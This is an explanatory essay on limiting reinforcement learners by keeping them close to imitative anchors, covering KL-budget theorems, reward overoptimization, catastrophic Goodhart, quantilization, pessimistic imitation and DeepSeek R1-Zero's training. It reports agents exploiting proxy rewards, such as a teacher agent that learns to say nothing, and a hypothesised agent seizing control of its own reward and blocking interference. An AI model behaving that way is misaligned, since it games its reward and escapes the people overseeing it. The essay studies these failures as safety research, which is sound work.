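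Let E be an event that has never happened before. For every program that predicts people, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ. Data from before E can't favour either program, so when E happens the twin still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The same holds for all the programs together, so the imitator must assign a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to the possibility that people will now start maximising the reward. A learner that starts maximising the reward when E happens therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

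In symbols, let x be the history so far and v any target below the highest expected reward that the imitator's model of the world allows. Then there is a policy π that is worth more than v and satisfies, in bits,

KL(π‖τ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v · τ(x)) + d.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x. K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the total reward, which is short if the program only adds up individual rewards. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. The third term describes a number that determines when the search for a good policy stops, and one can often choose v to make this number simple. The constant d covers the code for the search.

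If these terms added up to 30 bits, for example, the learner's divergence from human imitation would be about 21 nats. This total is the same whether the learner then maximises reward for ten steps or ten million. The learner can also imitate people until E happens, which adds no divergence and leaves the full amount available afterwards. The bound does not depend on how careful the demonstrators were, so it applies even if they would never have behaved this way.

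The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the budget. This is dangerous only if the learner is clever enough to find the policy and near-maximal reward is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could take control of its own reward and prevent anyone from interfering. They argue that this may be the only way to secure near-maximal reward permanently. That is plausible for some rewards, but the argument is separate from the theorem.

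### Why more training data helps so slowly

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound. More data makes the imitator more accurate in the kinds of situation people have already met. In new situations, more data only raises K(E), because the simplest events have already happened and the remaining ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to a person in the past month with the simplest new thing that happened in that person's second month of life.

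This increase is extremely slow. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that "step T has arrived" is always a new event, and describing it takes only a program that produces the number T. After a billion steps, step 10¹² is still to come, and after that step 10¹⁰⁰, which takes hardly more symbols to write down. However much data the imitator has seen, some later time step has a short description.

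The proof does not show how soon a simple new event will occur, and no real machine will reach step 10¹⁰⁰. The practical concern comes from more ordinary surprises. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions, despite enormous data sets.

Other measures of distance can be worse. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a cap of 0.01, a learner may, in one run out of a hundred, do something that people never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that such a learner takes an action more often than its anchor does only if that action maximises the reward, even if the anchor copies people perfectly.

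### A teacher that learns to say nothing

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour with a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent writes the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model writes the student's. A small classifier scores how positive each of the student's replies sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives this score as its reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The Mixtral base model is also the anchor.

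The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each nat. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. With a higher penalty, the agent never learned much. So they built a hard limit into the agent's network that kept it from using more than 10 or 20 nats in a whole conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

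The agents learned to leave the teacher's lines blank. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. A cheerful answer would score higher, but empty exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agents switched from double to single spacing to fit in more.

Most of the divergence from the base model came at the beginning. The base model assigns a low probability to the first blank line, but after several it assigns a high probability to another, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The 10-nat agents silenced the student less reliably, although they used nearly all the divergence they were allowed. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limits, blank replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents.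 The average divergence per token had halved, so it was a poor measure of how strange the behaviour was. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the total divergence instead.

They then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one with less optimisation:

| Transcripts compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
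|---|---|---|
| base model and 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| base model and 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95 per cent margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. These figures compare the agents with the model of people. Cohen and colleagues use the size of the budget to argue that the agents had also moved far from people themselves. If people do something with probability p, an agent that always does it is ln(1/p) nats from people. A distance of 10 nats corresponds to p = e^(−10), about one in 22,000. They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats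 of the model but more than 10 nats from people.

The argument is reasonable but less secure than the arithmetic makes it look. Nobody counted such conversations. The web also contains worksheets and forms with blank lines after a speaker's name, so the pattern may be more common in Mixtral's training data than one would guess from real lessons. The one-in-22,000 figure also assumes that the agent shows this behaviour in nearly every conversation. If it did so in only half of them, the divergence would exceed 10 nats only if people were silent in fewer than about one conversation in two billion.

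The experiment used one small task, a crude reward and a weak automated judge of the results. It supports the idea that a reward-seeking agent can steer an imitative model into simple behaviour for a small one-off penalty. It did not test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general; silence happened to be both simple and highly rewarded in this task. The agent taught badly but caused no catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

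In the discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested also measuring the divergence between summaries of the text, because a strange conversation should have a strange summary. This might help if the summaries had a tighter limit than the full text. A summary cannot diverge more than the full text does, so if both limits were 10 nats, the one on summaries would have no effect. The reader had not tested the idea.

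### When the reward is wrong

A proxy reward also has errors, and a learner can exploit them even if the model of human behaviour is accurate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, optimised language models against these proxies, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

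They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward followed

d(α − β d) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps going up. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, best-of-n would do best at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Larger proxies gave better results, and so did more training data.

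In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty did not change the relation between distance and gold reward. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more nats than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A given number of nats does not correspond to a fixed level of risk, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

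The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

More recent work shows how the useful budget depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the average improvement in true quality cannot exceed

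σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can at best identify the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with their number. When K is larger than the logarithm, the extra nats cannot bring any further improvement, and they give the learner more room to exploit errors in the proxy.

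Aouad and colleagues tested the rough form of this law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. This form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. Doubling the number of comparisons allows only about 0.7 nats of extra budget, and going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the best achievable improvement by about 22 per cent. These comparisons are data about the reward, whereas Cohen and colleagues were concerned with data about how people act. In both cases, collecting much more data allows only a slightly larger budget.

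### Rare, enormous errors

With some kinds of error, even a tiny budget gives no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into the true value of an outcome and an error, and distinguishes errors by their *tails*, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

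Suppose the anchor policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million runs. A learner that gets such a reward in one of every hundred runs, and otherwise copies the anchor, raises its average reward by about 10 with a KL divergence from the anchor of 0.08 nats. It can achieve the same gain with less divergence by seeking larger, rarer rewards. Rewards above a million occur once in a trillion runs under the anchor, and getting one in every 100,000 runs also adds about 10, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t), both strategies require a divergence of about 10 nats.

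Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the anchor. If true value is light-tailed, the extra reward comes almost entirely from error, and the average true value is no better than the anchor's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing useful, although the rare outputs with extreme scores could also be harmful.

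If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value rises without limit as the designer weakens the penalty. Independence probably fails in practice. For example, a long, confident answer may be better than a short one and also fool the raters more.

To see which kind of error real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The results were consistent with light tails, except for one ambiguous case where the texts were random strings of tokens. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Producing the best one they found 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So these models seem safe from this failure. But the tests covered only two fairly small models, and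 rewards from other sources, such as money earned, could have heavy tails.

Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it would not prevent the failure in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because the total reward there already lies between 0 and 1.

### Choosing from the top fraction of human actions

*Quantilization* limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes the method, which Jessica Taylor developed there. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the trusted distribution by expected reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their original relative probabilities.

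Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

because all the probability now falls on a fraction q of the original distribution. If no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm cannot exceed 1/q times the original either, provided that harm counts as a cost that is never negative. For q = 0.01, a risk of one in a million becomes at most one in 10,000. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful. In the worst case, all of them are in the top fraction.

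A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never diverges from its trusted distribution by more than ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a learner limited only to 4.6 nats of divergence could raise the same one-in-a-million risk to about 38 per cent, because it can use all of the allowed divergence to make one kind of action more likely. Quantilization is therefore a much stricter rule than a KL limit of the same size.

Limiting harm with a quantilizer reduces performance. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer does about as well as a typical action from the best 1% of what people do, and it will almost never choose the best plan if only one person in a million would think of it. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm earns more reward, so a designer who knows nothing else about the possible harms cannot avoid this loss.

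Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined what happens when the reward also leaves out good effects. Taylor's guarantee then holds only if there is a limit to how good those effects can be. Without a limit, a few very beneficial actions could offset large harms in the human average, and the top fraction of actions might contain the harms without the benefits.

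Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learners at the real goal in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers learned to copy the best-scoring demonstrations, so errors in copying may have outweighed the benefit of selecting them.

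*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related guarantee for an agent that explores a set of states, some of which show a falsely high reward. The agent picks at random among all states with a reward above a threshold, rather than going to the one with the highest reward. For example, if one state in a hundred is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupt states shrinks, assuming, among other things, that it can stay in any state it chooses.

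The limit on harm becomes much weaker over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row and the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1, the disaster could become 10¹⁰ times as likely. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An agent could quantilize over whole plans instead, but then it would need a trusted distribution over them.

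In practice, that distribution would again be a model of people. If the model gives a probability of one in a million to something people never do, the quantilizer may do it once in 10,000 runs. That is still a far better guarantee than a KL budget would give.

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to an author in Forethought's newsletter. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n sampling as a simple approximation, which can make any answer at most n times as likely. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward eventually falls under this method too, so the limit on harm does not ensure that a larger n gives better results.

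### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the model of human behaviour that the machine is kept close to. They would use the *pessimistic imitator*, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed earlier. It keeps a set of models of the demonstrator that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

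Suppose three plausible models of human behaviour give three possible actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4, 0). The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, (0.6, 0.1, 0). These add up to 0.7, so it asks for help with probability 0.3. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and leave the third action some probability, but the pessimistic imitator gives it none, because in two of the models people never take it.

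If the true description of people is among the plausible models, the pessimist never gives an action more probability than people do. KL(π‖pessimist) is then at least as large as KL(π‖h), so any policy that stays within a budget relative to the pessimist also stays within it relative to people. This restores the protection that real human behaviour would provide, including the rule that a learner never does what people never do. A setting α determines how many models count as plausible. If α is small enough, the true description stays in the set forever with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, but a smaller α also admits more models that can disagree, which leads to more questions.

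Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if the imitator's probability of asking for help at each step is cubed, the sum of these cubes over infinite time is finite. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, but the total number of questions can still be large. If the probability fell as t^(−0.4), for example, the condition would hold, and a person would still have to be available to answer about 6,600 questions in the first million steps.

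Nobody can run the pessimistic imitator as defined, because it compares all possible programs, and Cohen and colleagues tested no approximation. They consider using a small group of separately trained models, but are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. If all the models share a blind spot, their predictions will agree and the system won't request help when it should. Even a working version would lose some performance, because the best plan may be one that no demonstrator would follow.

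Later work tries other forms of pessimism. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to choosing among n answers, to reduce the exploitation of errors in the reward. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do without an anchor and make the agent cautious in new situations. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward as low as −L as possible, for some large L. After a long period of high rewards, an untried scheme could, by the agent's estimate, lower its reward far more than raise it.

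If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a trusted *mentor* (a person or another program) takes over until that value rises above −1. For example, when L is 100, a plan with a 97 per cent chance of a steady reward of 1 and a 3 per cent chance of a steady −100 has an expected value of 0.97 − 3 = −2.03. If that is the best plan, the mentor acts. The agent also hands over control at random times to learn from the mentor. The probability of starting such a period falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

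Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. This matters because, in the theorem about imitation, a simple new event gave the learner the opportunity to escape its constraint.

The guarantee does not cover harmful events that are too complex, and once a mentor has caused an event, the agent may cause it again. The mentor also has to know a safe action in situations nobody has met before. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent relies on a prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave practical approximations to future work.

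## Language models trained by trial and error

Language is also a convention, and trial and error can erode it. Researchers at Facebook trained pairs of programs to bargain in English over a few books, hats and balls, with each program given private values for the items. The programs first learned to imitate human negotiators. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) reports that they bargained much better once they also trained to get more valuable deals. But when both partners kept learning from the reward, their messages drifted from English.

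The reward depended only on the items each program ended up with. A sentence no person would write could get the same reward as a grammatical one if the partner responded to it in the right way, and the partner was adapting too. The researchers therefore trained one partner to imitate people and then stopped updating it, so that the learner had to stay understandable to it. They also mixed in supervised updates, which trained the learner to imitate human dialogues. They left making the wording more varied "without diverging from human language" to future work.

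*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) used the same collection of 5,805 dialogues. It measured bargaining by the reward and the share of dialogues that ended in agreement, and separately measured how human-like the wording was by *perplexity*. If a model typically gives a probability of one fifth to each word people used, its perplexity is 5, and lower is better. The agents chose a hidden code for what to say, and a separate network, trained on human dialogues, turned the code into words. The reward changed only the choice of code, so it could not corrupt the wording directly.

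Developers of chat assistants later relied on a KL penalty, using as the anchor a model that had already imitated human-written answers. Such a model gives garbled text a tiny probability. If the anchor would write a garbled sentence once in 10²⁶ attempts, a learner that always writes it diverges by about 60 nats. Even a penalty of 0.02 per nat then subtracts 1.2 points from the reward. The penalty keeps language readable without anyone having to define readability, although a learner can still find strange behaviour that is fairly likely under the anchor, as the silent teacher did.

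### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Researchers usually taught language models to reason by showing them worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues suspected that such examples held models back, because people leave out steps such as checking their work, and a model that copies people may never look for other methods (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without worked solutions after pretraining. The company first described the model in January 2025, and the peer-reviewed article followed in September. A longer revision of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), appeared in January 2026.

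Training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The model received a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, with no advice on how to reason.

The researchers then collected problems whose answers a program could check. The reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave a score of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For programming, it ran the code on test cases. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they had no easy way to check them. A second, smaller rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in their proper places.

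DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because a model tends to find and exploit their errors during long training. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* makes a similar point about the choice of subjects, noting that mathematical answers can be verified, whereas judgements of whether a reply is helpful are subjective.

The updates used *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, typically 16, and the program scores each answer against the rest of its group:

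Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set factor in one round of updates.

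The program scores only the final answer, so a good argument with a slip in the last line gets 0, and a muddled one that happens to reach the right number gets 1. Over many problems, ways of writing that tend to end in correct answers become more common.

The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The average human competitor scored far lower. The first version of the paper gave 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9, so older accounts often use the lower figure.

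The model also began to write longer answers, which grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and to check and revise its own work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, but it wasn't new to the base model. The web contains plenty of writing in which people think aloud and say "wait" when they notice a mistake.

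Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero had no tree search to imitate. DeepSeek tried tree search on language but abandoned it as a training method, because a model can choose among far more continuations at each step than a chess player has moves, and the researchers could not train a network to judge half-finished answers reliably. R1-Zero could therefore learn only from its own attempts, and only if some of them were right by chance.

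A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution to a competition problem, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. The method works because it starts from a pretrained base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many written-out chains of reasoning, and this enabled the model to produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Although R1-Zero's reinforcement learning stage used no demonstrations of reasoning, its pretraining text had included an enormous number of them. People had also written most of the problems and the reference answers.

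### What R1 gained from curated examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand curated examples. According to the first version of the paper, the aim was to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. According to the revision, the motive was "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking in the first person.

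Most of these examples came from R1-Zero rather than from people solving problems. R1-Zero wrote many solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 thus learned to imitate how people write, using reasoning that a machine had found.

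The training then went through four stages. The model after the curated examples is called Dev1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems produced Dev2. For Dev3, the researchers fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning that an earlier version had written and the rest covering writing, factual questions and other general tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning, partly with reward models trained on ranked answers, gave R1. The revision and the article by Guo and colleagues report the same scores for each stage:

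| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
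| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 is better than R1-Zero at programming, and much better at following instructions and writing answers that a judging model prefers. The results in mathematics and science are mixed, and R1-Zero is still significantly ahead of the finished R1 on two tests. In the first version of the paper, R1 led R1-Zero on the AIME by almost 9 points. The corrected lead is 1.9 points, less than one problem in a competition of 30.

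R1-Zero's lead on the other two tests is consistent with the limit claim, since it trained without human-style examples, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those examples. R1's reinforcement learning also used different data and an extra reward for keeping to one language, and R1 had to become good at many more things. Dev1's score is evidence against the claim, because imitating a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent before it had done any reinforcement learning of its own.

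Training with a narrow reward improved R1-Zero's mathematics but made it worse at following instructions. The base model scored 58.6 on IF-Eval and R1-Zero scored 46.6, because the reward had no term for obeying requests about length or layout.

To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the language of the question. The researchers tested this reward on a much smaller model of 7 billion parameters, which had learned from R1's outputs. Without the reward, the smaller model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept its language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but programming scores fell. The paper shows this drop in a graph and describes it only as slight. Nobody reported the same test on the full-size model, so the effect on R1's scores is unknown.

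A separate test suggests that the readability of R1-Zero's reasoning depends on the task. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) tested both models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. R1-Zero solved 14 per cent of them and R1 solved 15.8 per cent (the analysis's text gives 15). R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, nearly twice as many as R1, but the testers found little or no incoherence in what it wrote.

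ARC Prize concludes from this that human-labelled reasoning is unnecessary for accurate and readable reasoning wherever answers are easy to verify. The similar scores are weak evidence for this, because both are low. OpenAI's o1 scored between 20.5 and 35 per cent on the same puzzles at the time, and newer models have since come close to solving them all. ARC Prize also proposes that R1-Zero can develop a private language for reasoning, but its finding of little incoherence doesn't support that idea. Its headline that R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck" is true only of the worked solutions.

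### New abilities or better selection

According to DeepSeek, the base model supplies candidates and reinforcement learning picks the good ones. This raises the question of whether such training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model reliable on one and hopeless on the other:

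| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| after training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is fifteen times as good with one attempt, but the untrained model does better with 256 attempts because it can still occasionally solve B.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models trained with *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, the general name for the kind of training R1-Zero had. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard training often raises pass@1 without expanding the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrows that range. On this view, R1-Zero's reasoning was already in the base model, which had learned it from people.

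The DeepSeek papers don't settle whether this applies to R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solves 79.8 per cent of AIME problems with one attempt at each and 90.0 per cent with 64, but gives no figure for the base model with 64 attempts.

The measure can overstate a weak model's ability. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 per cent chance of finding it in 256 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 1,000. A fair comparison therefore requires either reading the successful solutions, as Yue and colleagues did for some of the hardest problems, or using tasks such as programming, where guesses rarely pass.

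It is also unclear what it means for a model to "already have" an ability. A language model that samples its words gives almost every text some tiny probability, including the proof of any theorem, so with enough attempts it would solve everything. Calling an ability latent seems reasonable if a correct solution turns up once in 20 attempts, but means very little if it turns up once in a trillion. For a user who gets one answer and cannot check it, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5 to 90 per cent is a real gain whether or not the model already had the ability.

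Researchers at Nvidia published the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, also in 2025. Their method, *ProRL*, trains for much longer and on a wider range of tasks than was usual. They reported that the resulting model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and that the gains were greatest where the starting model had been weakest. A long run could achieve this by first making one part of a solution common, so that combinations including that part, which had been too rare to occur, begin to appear among the attempts. But the starting model had already learned to imitate R1's outputs, so the result does not show what trial and error can add to a model trained only on human text.

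Work from 2026 explains why ordinary training tends to stay within the base model's range. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6 per cent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that the problems at the edge of a model's ability are the ones that provide no signal. It argues that some outside structure has to make the reward informative first, and proposes a curriculum, which orders the training material to lead the model towards harder problems. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

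DeepSeek's failures fit this explanation. In early experiments, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve on the AIME, and their answers grew longer but repetitive. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' size, since larger ones did improve. Yet reinforcement learning brought Qwen2-Math-7B, an equally small model that specialises in mathematics, to 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the standard instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining text could not have included that model's reasoning. What a model has learned from human text probably matters as well as its size.

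Small models do better by imitating a stronger model than by their own trial and error. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0 per cent on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another model of that size, trained only to imitate 800,000 examples from R1, reached 72.6 per cent. Imitation can extend a model's range because a teacher, in this case another model, can show it solutions that it would never have found by itself.

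The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Short, standard training runs seem mainly to select among abilities the model already has. Longer or better-structured runs can probably add new ones, but the evidence comes from a few models, and people still have to design the structure.

### Systems that write their own problems

Training R1-Zero required tens of thousands of problems with known answers. Programs generated some of the logic puzzles, and in two systems from 2025 a model wrote the problems itself.

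In *Absolute Zero*, a single model both sets programming puzzles and solves them. It may have to predict what a short program will print, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to determine the right answer. The model also earns a reward for setting a puzzle, but only if it sometimes solves that puzzle and sometimes fails.

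*R-Zero* starts with two copies of the same base model. One, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers each of them several times. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree, which suggests that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. The solver trains on its own majority answer as if it were correct, with no interpreter to check it.

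Answers from one model are likely to share mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't remove them. R-Zero reports that the majority answers became less accurate as the questions grew harder. If this continues, the solver will increasingly learn to repeat its own errors. Absolute Zero doesn't have this problem, because the interpreter gives the correct output whatever the model answers, but it can only set problems that can be expressed as code.

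Neither system uses human-written problems in this stage of training, but both need a base model that learned from human text. People also chose the subject, wrote the rule for deciding when a problem is worth setting, and in one case wrote the programming language and its interpreter. The interpreter serves the same purpose as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

### Training without a KL penalty

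A program that compares answers has fewer errors for the language model to exploit than a learned reward model does, so some developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty.

DeepSeek kept a weak form of the penalty. For its 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero, it lists a coefficient λ of 0.001 and replaces the anchor with a copy of the latest model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,000 steps. After the first 400 steps, the penalty no longer measures distance from the base model and only slows the model's movement away from the latest anchor. The researchers updated the anchor because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and they wanted to leave room for exploration while keeping training stable.

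They also changed how they apply the penalty. The older algorithm, PPO, subtracts it from the reward at every token, so a long answer accumulates a large penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may discourage long reasoning, so they put the penalty directly into the training loss instead. Cohen and colleagues wanted developers to watch the total divergence, but here penalizing the total hinders longer answers.

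Two widely used recipes from 2025, *DAPO* and *Dr. GRPO*, omit the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from that starting point anyway. It also raises the upper limit in the clipping rule so that unlikely words can become common more quickly.

Without a penalty, a model stays near its starting point mainly because of how it learns. It begins with the base model's weights and changes them in small steps. Training can only reinforce answers that the current model writes, and at first these are all fairly likely under the base model. Once all the answers in a group are right, their scores are zero and the changes stop.

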